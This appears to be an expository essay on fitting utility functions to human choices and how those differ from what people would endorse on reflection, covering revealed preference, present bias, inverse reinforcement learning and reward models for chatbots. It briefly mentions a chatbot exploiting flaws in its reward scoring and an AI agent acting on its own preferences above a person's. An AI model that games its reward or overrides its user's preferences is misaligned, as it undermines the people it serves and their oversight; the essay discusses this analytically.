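# Utility functions fitted to human behaviour and what people would endorse on reflection

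## Fitting a utility function to behaviour, and what endorsement on reflection means

A utility function assigns a number to each option a person might face, with higher numbers for options the person prefers. Economists estimate these functions from people's choices and use them to predict how a new tax or price will change what people do. Artificial intelligence (AI) researchers estimate them so that a machine can act for a person by seeking the outcomes that score highest. People might not accept those outcomes after thinking them over, even if the function reproduces every observed choice.

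Nineteenth-century economists largely took "utility" to mean a quantity of pleasure, and they explained decisions as a search for more of it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006), Vilfredo Pareto objected that nobody could measure pleasure accurately and that social scientists should confine themselves to how people rank options. In 1938 Paul Samuelson went further and proposed to define preference by choice, without reference to mental states. Few economists went as far as Samuelson, but the modern utility function does represent an ordering of options. A higher number means that an option ranks higher, not necessarily that the person enjoys it more or is better off with it.

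### From choices to numbers

The economist Dean, in *A Representation Theorem for Utility Maximization*, describes someone who picks Jaffa Cakes over a Kit Kat, a Kit Kat over Lays crisps, and Jaffa Cakes over Lays. Utilities of 3, 2 and 1 respectively reproduce these choices, as do 100,000, −1 and −2. Any numbers in the same order would work, so the choices show that the Kit Kat ranks above the crisps, but not by how much.

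Some sets of choices fit no utility function. If a person picks x over y, y over z, and z over x, then x would need a higher number than y, y than z, and z than x, which is impossible. Dean's general condition, the generalised axiom of revealed preference, rules out all such loops. If a chain of choices leads from x down to y, the person must never choose y and turn down x. A set of choices has a utility function if and only if it meets this condition, even when the analyst has seen only some of the choices the person could make.

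Loops can also appear or vanish depending on how finely the analyst describes the options. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of a polite dinner guest who declines the last apple in the bowl when the alternative is no fruit, but takes the apple when there is also an orange. No ranking of "apple", "orange" and "nothing" reproduces these choices, but a ranking that separates "the last piece of fruit" from "an apple with fruit left over" does. The problem is that redescribing the options in this way can make any behaviour fit a ranking, even one that doesn't help predict other choices. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) gives the extreme case of a shopper who buys ten apples and then two oranges. A function that assigns a value of one to exactly that sequence of purchases fits perfectly but doesn't help predict what the shopper will buy on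 the next trip.

A utility function fits behaviour exactly if it reproduces every choice in the data it was fitted to, or every choice probability where the choices vary. A single ranking of outcomes is enough to fit consistent choices, but only a function that also depends on when or how the question was asked can fit inconsistent choices exactly.

### The logit rule, and a person at 11 p.m.

People faced with the same two options do not always pick the same one. The usual way to handle this is the logit rule, which turns a difference in utility into a probability:

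P(A rather than B) = exp(u(A)) / (exp(u(A)) + exp(u(B)))

The probability that a person picks A depends only on the gap between A's utility and the other option's. A gap of zero gives 50%, a gap of 1 gives about 73%, and a gap of 2 gives about 88%. The gap equals the natural logarithm of the odds of picking A, so an analyst who knows how often a person picks A can calculate it. Choice frequencies therefore show how far apart the two utilities are, which a single choice cannot, although the unit is the amount of randomness in the person's choices.

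Suppose that at 11 p.m. a person picks another hour of video over going to sleep 80% of the time. The fitted utility gap is ln(0.8/0.2), about 1.39, in favour of video. When asked a week ahead what they would like to do that same evening, the person picks sleep 65% of the time, which gives a gap of ln(0.65/0.35), about 0.62, in favour of sleep.

No single pair of numbers for "video" and "sleep" can produce both gaps. A function that also takes the time of asking as an input can fit both exactly, with one gap for 11 p.m. and another for a week ahead. But it doesn't determine which gap a machine should act on.

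An analyst might still fit a single utility gap between video and sleep and accept the best compromise. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) show in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that the standard fitting procedure then finds the logit probabilities closest to the observed ones, weighting each comparison by how often it appears in the data. For the person above, this amounts to averaging. With equal numbers of late-night and week-ahead observations, the fitted chance of choosing video is 57.5%, and video ranks first. If three quarters of the observations come from a week ahead, the chance drops to about 46%, and sleep ranks first. The order flips when late-night observations make up a third of the data. So the ranking depends on how many observations were collected at each time, which has no bearing on how the person's evening should go.

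With three or more options, the logit rule can fail even when the timing doesn't change. Pukdee and colleagues proved that a single set of scores can fit the choices only if the odds multiply. For example, if someone picks A over B four to one and B over C four to one, they must pick A over C sixteen to one, or about 94% of the time. If they pick A over C 80% of the time instead, their order of preference is still clear, but no set of scores fits their choices exactly under the logit rule.

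The 80% is also ambiguous, because the rule doesn't explain why the person goes to bed on one night in five. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys an economic tradition in which the person always picks the best option, and the variation comes from circumstances that the person can see and the analyst cannot, such as a headache. On this reading, going to bed was right for the person that night. AI researchers more often treat the variation as noise around a best choice, which would make going to bed a mistake. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe the standard model in AI, Boltzmann rationality, as the logit rule with a parameter that ranges from random choice to perfect optimisation.

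The difference matters little to a machine that imitates people, since it can play the video four nights in five and recommend sleep when someone asks in advance. It matters a good deal under the proposal in *What is ambitious value learning?*, an essay on AI safety. The proposal is to learn an explicit utility function from human behaviour and have an AI system maximise it, so that the system does better for people than they do for themselves. A machine that maximises the 11 p.m. numbers and treats the fifth night as noise starts another video every night, while one that maximises the week-ahead numbers in the same way turns the screen off every night. Both machines are more extreme than the person they learned from.

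### What endorsement on reflection is

A person endorses an outcome on reflection if they accept it after learning the relevant facts and thinking it over without manipulation. The person above would have to know, for instance, how the extra hour affects the following day, and have time to weigh that against the pleasure of the hour without anyone steering the conclusion. The invented numbers don't show what they would then endorse. The week-ahead answer sounds more considered, but the person giving it is not tired from a long day and may underrate the one free hour in it.

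A stated preference is easy to confuse with endorsement, but it is whatever a person says when asked, informed or not. People can also state their preferences poorly. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) compared instructions that people wrote for an AI agent with choices the same people made, and found that as few as two choices matched the predictive value of the written instructions. Most of the gap between the methods came from people's difficulty in putting their preferences into words, and people often picked the less accurate method when given the choice. However, the comparison measured only prediction, and a person may reject on reflection a preference that two choices reveal quite accurately.

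Momentary satisfaction is how much a person enjoys something at the time, such as a video at 11.40 p.m. It can be high even on a night that the person would rather have spent asleep. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note that "preference" may mean a disposition to choose, a liking, or a judgement with everything considered. In this example, the person's liking and judgement can easily conflict.

Regret comes after a decision and depends on luck as much as judgement. Someone who goes to bed early and misses a broadcast their friends are all discussing may regret it and still accept the decision, while a person who never connects late nights with bad mornings may regret nothing. Looking back from a later date does not by itself remove the difficulty. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) defines reflective endorsement as the degree to which a course of events keeps the person's support when judged by their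 preferences at a fixed end point. The result depends on where that end point falls, and a year of nightly video may shape the tastes by which the person then judges the year. This is the reason for requiring that no manipulation take place, which is hard to check.

A sceptic could reply that reflection is just more behaviour. A person's policy, in the technical sense, specifies what they would do in every situation, including what they would say after a long and well-informed conversation. A function that fits the whole policy exactly reproduces both that answer and the 11 p.m. choice, and the fit gives no reason to favour one over the other. In the discussion beneath *What is ambitious value learning?*, one participant suggests relying on what people say about how they want their lives to go. Another replies that this assumes people can be mistaken in everything they do except in saying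 that.

### Three ways to fail

If a utility function fits a person's behaviour poorly, a machine that maximises it can produce outcomes the person rejects. The single compromise gap for video and sleep, for example, matches the person's behaviour neither at 11 p.m. nor a week ahead. Better data and more flexible models reduce this kind of error.

A utility function can fit a person's behaviour exactly and still not represent what the person would endorse on reflection. If someone would reject their late nights, a machine that uses a function fitted to their 11 p.m. choices will deliver what they reject, and a more accurate fit will make it do so more reliably.

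A utility function can also fit every past choice and still misrank outcomes that the person has not yet faced. Rawat and Rust give a simple demonstration. Let the score of each action be the logarithm of how often the person takes it, which is −0.22 for video and −1.61 for sleep. The gap of 1.39 fits the past choices perfectly. But the person was also considering the next day, and the video's score combines the value of watching tonight with the harm of a tired morning. Suppose the person's employer now moves the start of work from eight o'clock to noon. The person may well stay up more often, but the fitted scores still predict video 80% of the time because they contain no separate term for the morning that could change.

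### Two methods that fit rewards to people

Inverse reinforcement learning infers the reward that an agent pursues from its behaviour. A reward here is a utility attached to each step of a longer activity. The usual procedure starts with a guess at the reward, predicts how someone pursuing it would act, with some randomness given by the logit rule, and adjusts the guess until the predictions match the recorded behaviour. Because actions have later consequences, each prediction requires solving a planning problem. The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of used 110 million Google Maps trips to estimate how travellers trade off time, distance, hills, safety and scenery, and it improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24%. As with the late-starting job, but on a larger scale, many different rewards fit the same behaviour and can lead to different actions when the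 surroundings change. Rawat and Rust give the example of a self-driving car that learns a reward in a city and then drives badly on country roads.

Developers use human ratings of a machine's output to train chatbots. In the standard sequence, which Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) describe in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, raters see two answers to the same question and mark the better one. In one of their examples, the question is who the president of South Africa is, and the rater prefers an answer naming Cyril Ramaphosa to one naming Jacob Zuma. A second model, the reward model, learns to score answers so that differences in score match the raters' choices by the logit rule. The chatbot is then trained to give high-scoring answers, with a penalty for drifting too far from its earlier behaviour, because it may otherwise learn to exploit flaws in the scoring. *From Approximation to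 Emergence* (2026) notes that other AI systems or automatic checkers can supply the comparisons in place of people. When people supply them, the reward model is fitted to how they rate answers under instructions and time pressure. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that raters may favour a longer answer because it looks more helpful, or a confident one that is wrong. A reward model that fits such ratings exactly also learns those habits.

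### Five views

Some people think a machine should treat choices as the best guide to what people want, and that an outsider who overrides them is unlikely to know better. Others think behaviour shows what people value once the analyst has modelled their mistakes, such as the extra weight they give to the present. Sceptics argue that behaviour alone cannot separate values from mistakes, because different combinations of the two lead to the same behaviour. Many philosophers think the target should instead be what people would want if they were better informed and thought clearly. Others doubt that there is a single answer to that question, since the same person might reach different conclusions after hearing different arguments, or the same arguments in a different order.

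## The view that choices are the best guide to what people want

Samuelson's 1938 proposal aimed for a theory of consumer demand that used only prices, incomes and what people bought. Suppose apples and loaves cost $1 each, and a shopper with $10 buys six apples and four loaves. The shopper could have afforded four apples and six loaves, so the purchase reveals a preference for the first basket. Samuelson's main requirement, which economists now call the weak axiom of revealed preference, is that the shopper never reveals the opposite preference. If loaves rise to $2 and the shopper spends $16 on four apples and six loaves, the two purchases break the axiom, because the first basket would have cost only $14.

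The axiom gave economists a way to test the theory of demand and to judge changes in the economy. If prices and wages change and a shopper who can still afford the old basket buys a different one, economists count the shopper as better off. Critics dispute the inference that people are better off with what they choose.

In *The Case for Mindless Economics*, Gul and Pesendorfer (2005) defended economics based only on choices against colleagues who wanted to bring in psychology and brain scans. They argued that if a theory inspired by psychology predicts different choices, economists can test it on choices, and if it doesn't, it adds nothing. Their example was a person's dislike of risk, which no medical examination can measure and which shows only in the gambles the person takes.

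A critical reply on Econlib (2006) accepts part of this, agreeing that if two fields study different things, findings in one can't refute the other, just as a study of cats can't disprove a theorem about prime numbers. But choices often leave open questions that economists care about. A blog post, Noahpinion's *"The Case For Mindless Economics", 10 years on* (2015), gives the example of share prices, which depend on how investors feel about risk and what they expect to happen. Prices alone can't separate the two, but a survey of expectations might, and it might also improve predictions of prices. Schipper (2009), in *How mindless is standard economics really?*, argues that standard economics already relies on evidence other than choices, because no choice procedure can reveal everything in the theory.

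Researchers face the same difficulty when they study machines. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) pairs a language model's elicited beliefs with an estimate of its utility function to distinguish factual errors from misaligned preferences.

### Why defer to choices

One argument is that people have to give something up when they make a choice, but not when they answer a survey. Someone who tells a survey that they value sleep may just want to sound sensible, but if they watch another hour of video, they lose an hour of sleep. The argument works best when people feel the loss as they choose, as they do when paying at a shop till. Someone who keeps watching at 11 p.m. will mostly feel the loss the next morning, so the choice is weaker evidence of how much they mind being tired.

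The argument also gives little support for relying on the ratings that developers use to train chatbots. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) traces the use of such ratings as a substitute for values back to revealed preference theory. But a rater who picks the better of two answers doesn't have to bear the consequences of either, so the rating is closer to a survey response than to a purchase.

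The argument against paternalism is that nobody else has the standing to overrule a person's choice. Gul and Pesendorfer called welfare analysis based on brain evidence "a form of social activism", since it is used to advise people to change their preferences or to tell someone in authority to intervene. An outsider knows less about the person's life and doesn't bear the consequences of a bad decision. A parent of small children who stays up late looking at a screen, for example, may have no other quiet time. A company whose assistant switched off screens for people's own good would also be making that judgement for millions of people at once.

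Bernheim (2008), in *Behavioral Welfare Economics*, distinguishes three reasons to defer to people's choices. Choices may be good proxies for well-being. A general policy of deferring to them may lead to better government, even if some are poor. Or respecting a person's choice may matter in itself. The argument from paternalism draws mainly on the second and third reasons, so evidence that people sometimes choose badly doesn't defeat it.

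The third argument is that anyone who looks for a "true" preference behind the choice will end up supplying their own values. Bernheim describes a person who can split a prize equally with a partner or keep all of it, and who splits it to avoid guilt. This person might be happier if someone else imposed the selfish division, leaving them with the money and a clear conscience. Letting them choose whether to hand over the decision wouldn't show whether this is true, because handing it over would also make them responsible for the result, so they may refuse out of guilt again. No set of choices settles which outcome would make them happier. An economist who wants an answer must assume something about what the person's well-being depends on, and can't test that assumption against the choices.

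Noahpinion replies that deferring to choices is also a value judgement, as is any rule for weighing one person's gains against another's. That seems right, and it means that economics based only on choices is not neutral. A defender can still say that a single judgement, stated openly and applied to everyone, leaves less room for an analyst's tastes than a separate judgement about each person's evening. The guilt example is harder for the defender to answer, because it shows that even perfectly consistent choices may reveal little about well-being.

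### Choices against written instructions

Ellis and Huang directly tested whether an AI can better predict people's decisions from their past choices or from their written instructions. They asked 267 American adults to choose one lottery from each of 13 pairs, then write instructions for an AI agent that would choose between similar lotteries for them. Participants could look back at their choices while writing. The researchers gave one copy of the language model Claude Opus 4.5 a person's 13 choices and another copy only the written instructions. Each copy predicted what the person would pick in 13 new pairs, and its score was the share of those picks it got right.

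| What the AI agent received | New choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 65% |
| The person's written instructions | 71% |
| The person's 13 choices | 74% |
| Instructions that Claude wrote from the 13 choices | 73% |

The three-point advantage of choices over instructions is statistically clear but small, about 0.4 of a question per person. Two choices were enough to match the written instructions only if they came from the harder lotteries or from those designed to reveal inconsistency; two easy ones raised the score only to 68%. Choices did better than instructions for 46% of people, worse for 28%, and equally well for the rest.

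In this experiment, the agents' decisions could determine a person's bonus, so vague instructions could cost that person money. Careless talk therefore can't explain the advantage of choices, contrary to the argument about costs. Claude's written summaries of the choices did about as well as the choices themselves, so the problem lay in what people wrote rather than in the use of written language.

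The score measured only prediction, so an agent earned a point for predicting a pick even if the person might have called it a mistake on reflection. Some of the lotteries tested for such picks. One question offered a choice between a sure prize and an 80% chance of a larger one, and a related question offered the same prizes at a quarter of those chances, 25% and 20%. Under expected utility theory, the standard theory of choice under risk, a person who prefers the sure prize should also prefer the 25% chance, but people often switch. About three quarters of the participants showed at least one inconsistency of this general kind, and the advantage of choices over instructions was largest among those who showed the most. An agent that learns from choices may predict better partly because it picks up patterns that people don't describe, but that doesn't show whether people would keep those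 patterns once someone pointed them out.

The experiment also raises a problem for the view that people's choices should always be followed. Participants chose which agent should act for them, and among those for whom one agent was more accurate, only 56% picked it, which is statistically indistinguishable from guessing. If someone insists that their written instructions be followed, that is also a choice. A machine that relies on their past behaviour instead may predict them better, but it overrules that choice.

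### Measuring whether an AI agent follows a person's choices

Suleymanov (2026), in *A Revealed Preference Framework for AI Alignment*, applies the economists' revealed preference method to an AI agent that chooses for a person. In the model, the agent follows the person's preferences with probability α and its own preferences the rest of the time. Suleymanov calls α "compliance" and the similarity between the two sets of preferences "alignment." An agent with bad preferences and high compliance looks harmless, but a small drop in compliance could do a lot of damage.

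The method relies on the fact that, under the logit rule, the odds between two options stay the same whatever else is on offer. If the agent switches between two sets of preferences, adding a third option will generally change those odds, and the size of the change reveals α.

In one of Suleymanov's examples, a person chooses x, y and z in the proportions 3:2:1. The agent chooses each a third of the time, but when z is unavailable it chooses x only 7 times in 15. Its odds between x and y have shifted from even to 7:8, and comparing this shift with the person's own choices gives an α of one half. The analyst can then subtract the person's share of the agent's behaviour. The person chooses x half the time, so their share is half of that, or a quarter. The agent chooses x a third of the time, which leaves a twelfth of all choices to its own preferences. Since the agent follows those preferences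 half the time, it must choose x one time in six when it does. The same calculation gives one third for y and one half for z, so the agent's own ranking is the reverse of the person's.

An analyst who sees both the person's and the agent's choices can recover both sets of preferences and how often the agent defers to the person, unless the two choose identically. In that case the agent might share the person's preferences or merely defer to them. An analyst who sees only the agent's choices can nearly always recover the two sets of preferences if there are four or more options, but can't tell which set is the person's. The analyst therefore can't distinguish an agent that defers three quarters of the time from one that defers a quarter of the time if the two sets of preferences are swapped.

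These results assume that the person and the agent both follow the logit rule, that each has one fixed set of preferences, and that α doesn't vary with the options on offer. *Choice via AI* (2026) studies a different source of error, in which the agent misreads which options are available. The paper works out when the agent's recommendations will still match the person's preferences.

Suleymanov's framework treats a person's preferences as whatever fits their choices. Suppose an assistant follows someone's 11 p.m. preferences half the time and their week-ahead preferences the other half, with reading available as a third option. An analyst who compares the assistant only with the 11 p.m. choices would conclude that it complies half the time and otherwise follows its own preferences, although those preferences are also the person's. The framework can be used to detect an agent that departs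 from a given set of choices, but someone must first decide which set to use.

### When the choices conflict

The person in the earlier example usually picks video at 11 p.m. but sleep when asked a week ahead. Defenders of choice can argue that the week-ahead answer isn't a choice if nothing depends on it. To test it, they could offer the person a lock that turns off the screen at eleven, sold a week in advance for a small fee. Someone who won't buy the lock has given little reason to overrule the late-night choice, while someone who buys it has made a second choice that a machine can act on.

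In Gul and Pesendorfer's 2001 model, buying the lock and watching the video are both rational. As Bernheim explains, a person in the model can care about which options are available as well as which one they pick. Each option has a value and a temptation. The person picks the option with the highest total of the two, and the situation is worth that total minus the strongest temptation present. For example, sleep might have a value of 3 and no temptation, and video a value of 1 and a temptation of 4.

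- With the screen locked, the person sleeps, and the evening is worth 3.
- With video available, the person watches it, because its total is 5 against 3 for sleep. Subtracting the temptation of 4 leaves an evening worth 1.
- Resisting the video would be worse still, at 3 − 4 = −1, because of the effort of self-control.

This person wants the lock when choosing a week ahead, and wants the video on any night without one. A machine that follows these preferences would sell the lock and play the video, without treating either choice as a mistake. Economists who set aside the late-night choice as a product of present bias no longer treat choices as the best guide to what people want.

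The difficulty returns when someone buys the lock and then asks the machine to remove it at 11 p.m. The machine can't settle the matter by asking the person which request should win, because the answer may also depend on when it asks. Bernheim similarly points out that if a government copies whatever the person would choose in its place, the right policy depends on when the government happens to act. Defenders' best answer is probably to treat the lock like a contract, which the buyer can't cancel on a whim. That is a reasonable rule about who gets to decide, but it doesn't come from the person's choices.

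The way a developer trains a model may settle such conflicts without anyone intending it. Ellis and Huang gave agents a person's past choices and written instructions in cases where the two led to different predictions. Claude followed the instructions 67% of the time, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 49%. Ellis and Huang note that when present bias makes a person's choices differ from their words, the person's true preferences may be unclear, which makes it hard to judge any agent.

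### Choice as definition and choice as evidence

The stronger version of this view, which is easily confused with the weaker one, is that whatever a person chooses is good for them by definition. A machine that exactly fits and serves a person's choices then can't fail them, and someone who regrets every late night still had the best evenings available. No counterexample is possible, because the definition rules out any mismatch between what people choose and what is good for them. The definition also gives a machine no way to decide what is best when a person's choices conflict. If someone makes an equal split out of guilt, the machine has to treat that split as best for them, however they would have felt about the alternative.

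The weaker claim is that choice is the least bad evidence of what people want. This corresponds to Bernheim's first ground, that choices are good proxies for well-being. The claim can be wrong in particular cases. The lottery experiment gives it modest support as a claim about prediction, though more than a quarter of the participants were better represented by what they said than by what they chose. If people consistently revised certain choices after seeing a conflict, those choices would be weaker evidence of what they want. A defender of the weaker claim can accept this and still put the burden of proof on whoever wants to overrule a person's choice.

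A third position is that people's choices deserve respect in themselves, whether or not either claim is true. Someone may think the video is bad for the person, and even that the person would agree on reflection, and still hold that a machine has no right to turn it off. This view supports leaving the decision with the person, but it gives much less support to a machine that learns that the person watches late at night and starts the next video unasked.

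## The view that behaviour shows values once mistakes are modelled

Someone who smokes every day may wish to quit and regret every cigarette. A utility function fitted to this person's choices will rank smoking above not smoking and predict the next cigarette quite well. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, use this case to argue that a model can predict what people do without identifying what they value. Like many behavioural economists, they propose to keep using behaviour as evidence but to model the mistakes in it. On this view, behaviour reflects both values and errors, so an analyst who can describe the errors can infer the values.

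An error model is an assumption about how behaviour departs from what the person values. The logit rule is one if the analyst treats the variation in choices as random noise. But when a smoker wants to quit, the errors come from temptation, which pushes towards smoking every day. An analyst who treats these errors as noise will conclude that the person prefers to smoke.

### Removing present bias

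Present bias means giving extra weight to what happens now relative to everything later. Economists often describe it with a single number, β, which multiplies the value of anything that isn't immediate. A β of 1 means no bias, and a β of 0.5 halves the value of everything later.

Suppose an hour of video is worth 4 while the person watches it, a good night's sleep is worth 5.2 the next day, and β is 0.5.

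| When the person chooses | Video | Sleep | Gap | Predicted choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At 11 p.m. | 4 | 2.6 | 1.4 for video | Video 80% of the time |
| A week ahead | 2 | 2.6 | 0.6 for sleep | Sleep 65% of the time |
| With the bias removed | 4 | 5.2 | 1.2 for sleep | Sleep 77% of the time |

At 11 p.m. the video is immediate but the benefit of sleep comes later, so only sleep loses half its value. When the person chooses a week ahead, both lose half. One fixed pair of values can therefore reproduce both sets of choices from the earlier example, which no fixed pair could do without the bias. Under this model, the late-night choice is a mistake, and a machine acting on the person's values would favour sleep.

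This ranking doesn't depend on the size of the bias. If present bias is the only error, it can't change the order of two options that are both in the future, so the week-ahead choices show which one the person values more. A β of 0.8, with video worth 10 and sleep worth 10.75, fits the same frequencies, but sleep then leads by only 0.75. The size of the lead matters if a machine has to weigh sleep against something else, such as the annoyance of a locked screen. The ranking does depend on which choices count as mistaken, and in a rival account of the same frequencies, the week-ahead answers are the mistaken ones.

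### Inferring beliefs, biases and values together

Evans and colleagues tackled a harder problem, in which the analyst doesn't know the bias in advance and the person may have false beliefs. They used hyperbolic discounting, a form of present bias in which something d days away counts for 1/(1 + kd) of its value. If k is 1, a person prefers $100 today to $110 tomorrow, which counts for only $55. But the same person prefers $110 in 31 days (which counts for about $3.44) to $100 in 30 days (about $3.23).

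People with this bias also differ in how well they predict their own behaviour. A naive planner assumes that their priorities will stay the same, while a sophisticated planner expects to be tempted. The researchers illustrate this with a small grid of streets containing a vegetarian café, a noodle shop and two branches of a doughnut shop. Alice, who is naive, takes the shortest route towards the café but goes into a doughnut shop on the way. Beth has similar preferences but is sophisticated, so she takes a longer route that avoids the doughnuts.

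The method works backwards from a route to the person who might have taken it:

1. The analyst lists many possible people. Each has a particular set of values for the restaurants, beliefs about which are open, a strength of discounting, a degree of randomness, and a type: naive, sophisticated or unbiased.
2. A program calculates how likely each of these people would be to take the observed route.
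3. Bayes' rule raises the probability of the people who were likely to take that route and lowers the probability of the rest.

The result is a set of explanations with a probability for each, rather than a single utility function. Alice's route, for example, makes little sense if she just wanted doughnuts, because the other branch was closer. If she knows which restaurants are open and the two branches are identical, she is either very erratic or naive. If she is naive, she must value the café more than the doughnuts, or she wouldn't have set out for it, but not by enough to resist them. Beth's detour is more ambiguous, because if the noodle shop on her route is closed, she may have been avoiding temptation or may have wanted noodles without knowing it was closed.

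The researchers then gave the program data on three trips by one person, two ending at the doughnut shop and one at the café. The program estimated a 59% probability that the person preferred the café. A model without time inconsistency inferred that the person preferred doughnuts and could account for the café trip only as noise.

Evans and colleagues compared these inferences with people's own. They showed 120 people the routes and earlier trips which suggested that the traveller liked the café. These people gave the highest ratings to explanations in which the traveller yielded to temptation or avoided it. Another 71 people wrote their own explanations without seeing the earlier trips. Their three most common explanations for each route were also the three that the model rated highest, although false beliefs and plain preferences came ahead of temptation. Finally, 50 people saw the three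 trips, and 54% inferred that the traveller preferred the café.

That last figure has a margin of error of seven points, so it is compatible with an even split. The judges were also strangers looking at drawings of routes. Their agreement with the model suggests that its inferences resemble those people make about each other, but people can share a mistaken theory of why others act as they do. Alice was fictional, so she could not be asked whether, after thinking it over, she would want a machine to steer her past the doughnut shop. Evans and colleagues also call for a better standard than human judgement.

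### How accurate the error model must be

Researchers can't look up a real person's true values to check whether an inference is right. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, therefore simulated people whose values they had set. They distorted each simulated person's planning with a particular bias, such as short-sightedness, optimism or an exaggerated sense of control, and measured how well a program could recover the values from the behaviour.

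When the program treated a systematic error as random noise, it sometimes did worse than if it had ignored the behaviour and kept its initial guesses. But in many cases it did much better when it assumed the right type of error, even if it got the strength wrong. This suggests that knowing a person is present-biased can help even without knowing their β, which measures the strength of that bias.

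Chan and colleagues also found that a program can learn more about values from mistakes than from perfect behaviour, provided it knows what kind of mistakes they are. In one simulation, a driver had to merge into traffic. A far-sighted driver merged between the same two cars under all four sets of values the researchers chose, so the program learned almost nothing about how much the driver cared about speed. A short-sighted driver who cared a great deal about speed went off the road to overtake, which was worse driving but revealed what the driver wanted.

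### What researchers can now identify

Rawat and Rust's August 2026 review describes what extra information can narrow down the many rewards that fit the same behaviour. Economists often assume they know the value of one option in every situation. If they also know how the person discounts the future and what the person expects to happen, they can calculate the remaining rewards from the choice frequencies. Rawat and Rust also cite a 2021 proof by Cao and colleagues that observing the same person in two environments identifies rewards up to a constant, if actions have sufficiently different consequences in each. Yao and colleagues showed in 2024 that observing experts with different planning horizons can identify both their rewards and how they discount the future.

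Sometimes the analyst can assume the reward and infer the beliefs instead. Professional tennis players presumably want to win their service games, so economists used their serves to estimate how the players thought serve direction affected their chances. The economists concluded that the players' beliefs were distorted.

An anchor can also help to estimate present bias. The late-night and week-ahead frequencies provide only two equations for three unknowns: the value of video, the value of sleep, and β. Suppose the analyst also learns that, when asked a week ahead, the person prefers an hour of video to a blank hour 88% of the time. If a blank hour is worth zero, the discounted value of video must be 2, which gives the original values of 4 for video, 5.2 for sleep and 0.5 for β. But if the person finds a blank hour boring and it is worth −1, the same three frequencies imply a β of about 0.44,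 and sleep is worth 1.37 more than video instead of 1.2 more. Both versions fit the choices exactly. Rawat and Rust warn that a wrong anchor generally produces wrong rewards, however good the fit.

Most of these results also assume that people pursue their rewards as well as possible given their beliefs. In one exception, Hoiles and colleagues (2020) allow for the effort of paying attention and estimate it together with the reward. But Rawat and Rust find relatively little work on how to infer the rewards of people who choose suboptimally, or on how to tell whether such people can't optimise or have irrational beliefs. So the strongest results apply mainly to people who don't make the mistakes that this view depends on modelling.

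### When more engagement means less value

An error model can change what a company should conclude from its users' behaviour, even if the company only wants to make them happy. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, imagine a platform that measures happiness by how long people stay. Its users have an impulsive self and a deliberate self. After each video, the impulsive self may automatically start another. If it doesn't, the deliberate self decides whether to leave.

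Four quantities determine how a visit goes:

- v is the average value of a video to the deliberate self while it is still interested.
- W is what the person could have gained by spending the same time elsewhere.
- q is the probability that the deliberate self is still interested after each video.
- p is the probability that a video hooks the impulsive self into watching another. Kleinberg and colleagues call this quality "moreishness".

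On average, the person watches 1/(1 − q) videos that they want to watch, followed by p/(1 − p) that they don't. The expected length and value of a visit are therefore:

length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

value = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The deliberate self foresees this and stays away from the platform if the value would be negative. For example, suppose v is 3, W is 1 and q is 0.8, and the platform gradually makes its videos harder to stop watching.

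| Moreishness (p) | Videos watched | Value to the deliberate self |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.95 | 0 | 0, because the user quits |

The platform sees only the number of videos watched, which rises steadily as moreishness increases and then falls to zero. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only moreishness changes, the level that keeps people watching longest gives them no net value.

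A long visit can also be a good one. If the videos aren't moreish but hold the person's interest longer, with q at 0.9, the person watches 10 videos and gets a value of 20. In the original example, raising p to five sixths also leads the person to watch 10 videos, but their value is only 5. The platform can't tell these visits apart by their length, so it would need other evidence, such as users' answers about how long they had wanted to stay.

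Kleinberg and colleagues also work out when maximising time spent goes wrong. The content that keeps users longest must either be more moreish than the content that is best for them, or hold their interest for longer while giving less value per item. For example, a series of instructional videos might drag out what one short video could explain, which wastes time even if nobody watches on impulse. If nothing on the platform is very moreish and everything has roughly the same value, maximising time spent comes close to maximising value. Some moreishness may even be worth having if the more moreish videos are also better.

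The model shows that a platform can harm its users without a profit motive. Finding out how often this happens requires audits of real feeds. The model also assumes that only the deliberate self's preferences count, so it leaves out any enjoyment the impulsive self might get from the extra videos.

### Dropping suspect choices

In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, Bernheim and Rangel (2008) propose a way to judge welfare without a theory of people's mental processes. The analyst separates the options from the conditions under which someone chooses, such as the time of day or the order of a menu. Option A ranks above option B if the person never chooses B when A is available, whatever the conditions. If the choices conflict, the two options remain unranked.

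The rule therefore doesn't rank video against sleep. But it ranks both above sorting old emails if the person would choose either one over the emails, both at 11 p.m. and a week ahead. A machine following the rule would then not open the inbox, but the rule wouldn't determine whether it should play the video. Strictly, the rule requires that the person never pick the lower option, so an analyst with real data would first have to decide which occasional picks to treat as noise.

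The rule never overrules a choice: if a person is willing to pick an option from a set, nothing else in that set ranks above it. Its rankings also never form a loop, even when the choices do. Suppose someone picks a over b, b over c, and c over a, but picks a when all three are available. Then a ranks above b, and b above c, but a and c are unranked relative to each other because the person has picked each when the other was available. Bernheim and Rangel prove that any other rule that never overrules choices leaves more pairs of options unranked.

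Some of the gaps are hard to fill. Bernheim and Rangel describe a shopper who picks strawberry jam from two flavours but buys nothing when offered thirty. The shopper may not want jam that day, or may find thirty jars too many to compare. Under the rule, either buying the strawberry jam or buying nothing could be the best choice from the thirty.

An analyst might try to avoid these conflicts by treating "video chosen at 11 p.m." and "video chosen a week ahead" as different options, much as the dinner guest distinguished the last apple from any other apple. Bernheim and Rangel object that this makes the choices useless to anyone acting on the person's behalf. If a machine makes the decision, the option becomes "video chosen by the machine", and the person has never chosen between options of that kind. A car's colour can be part of the option because it is the same whoever picks the car.

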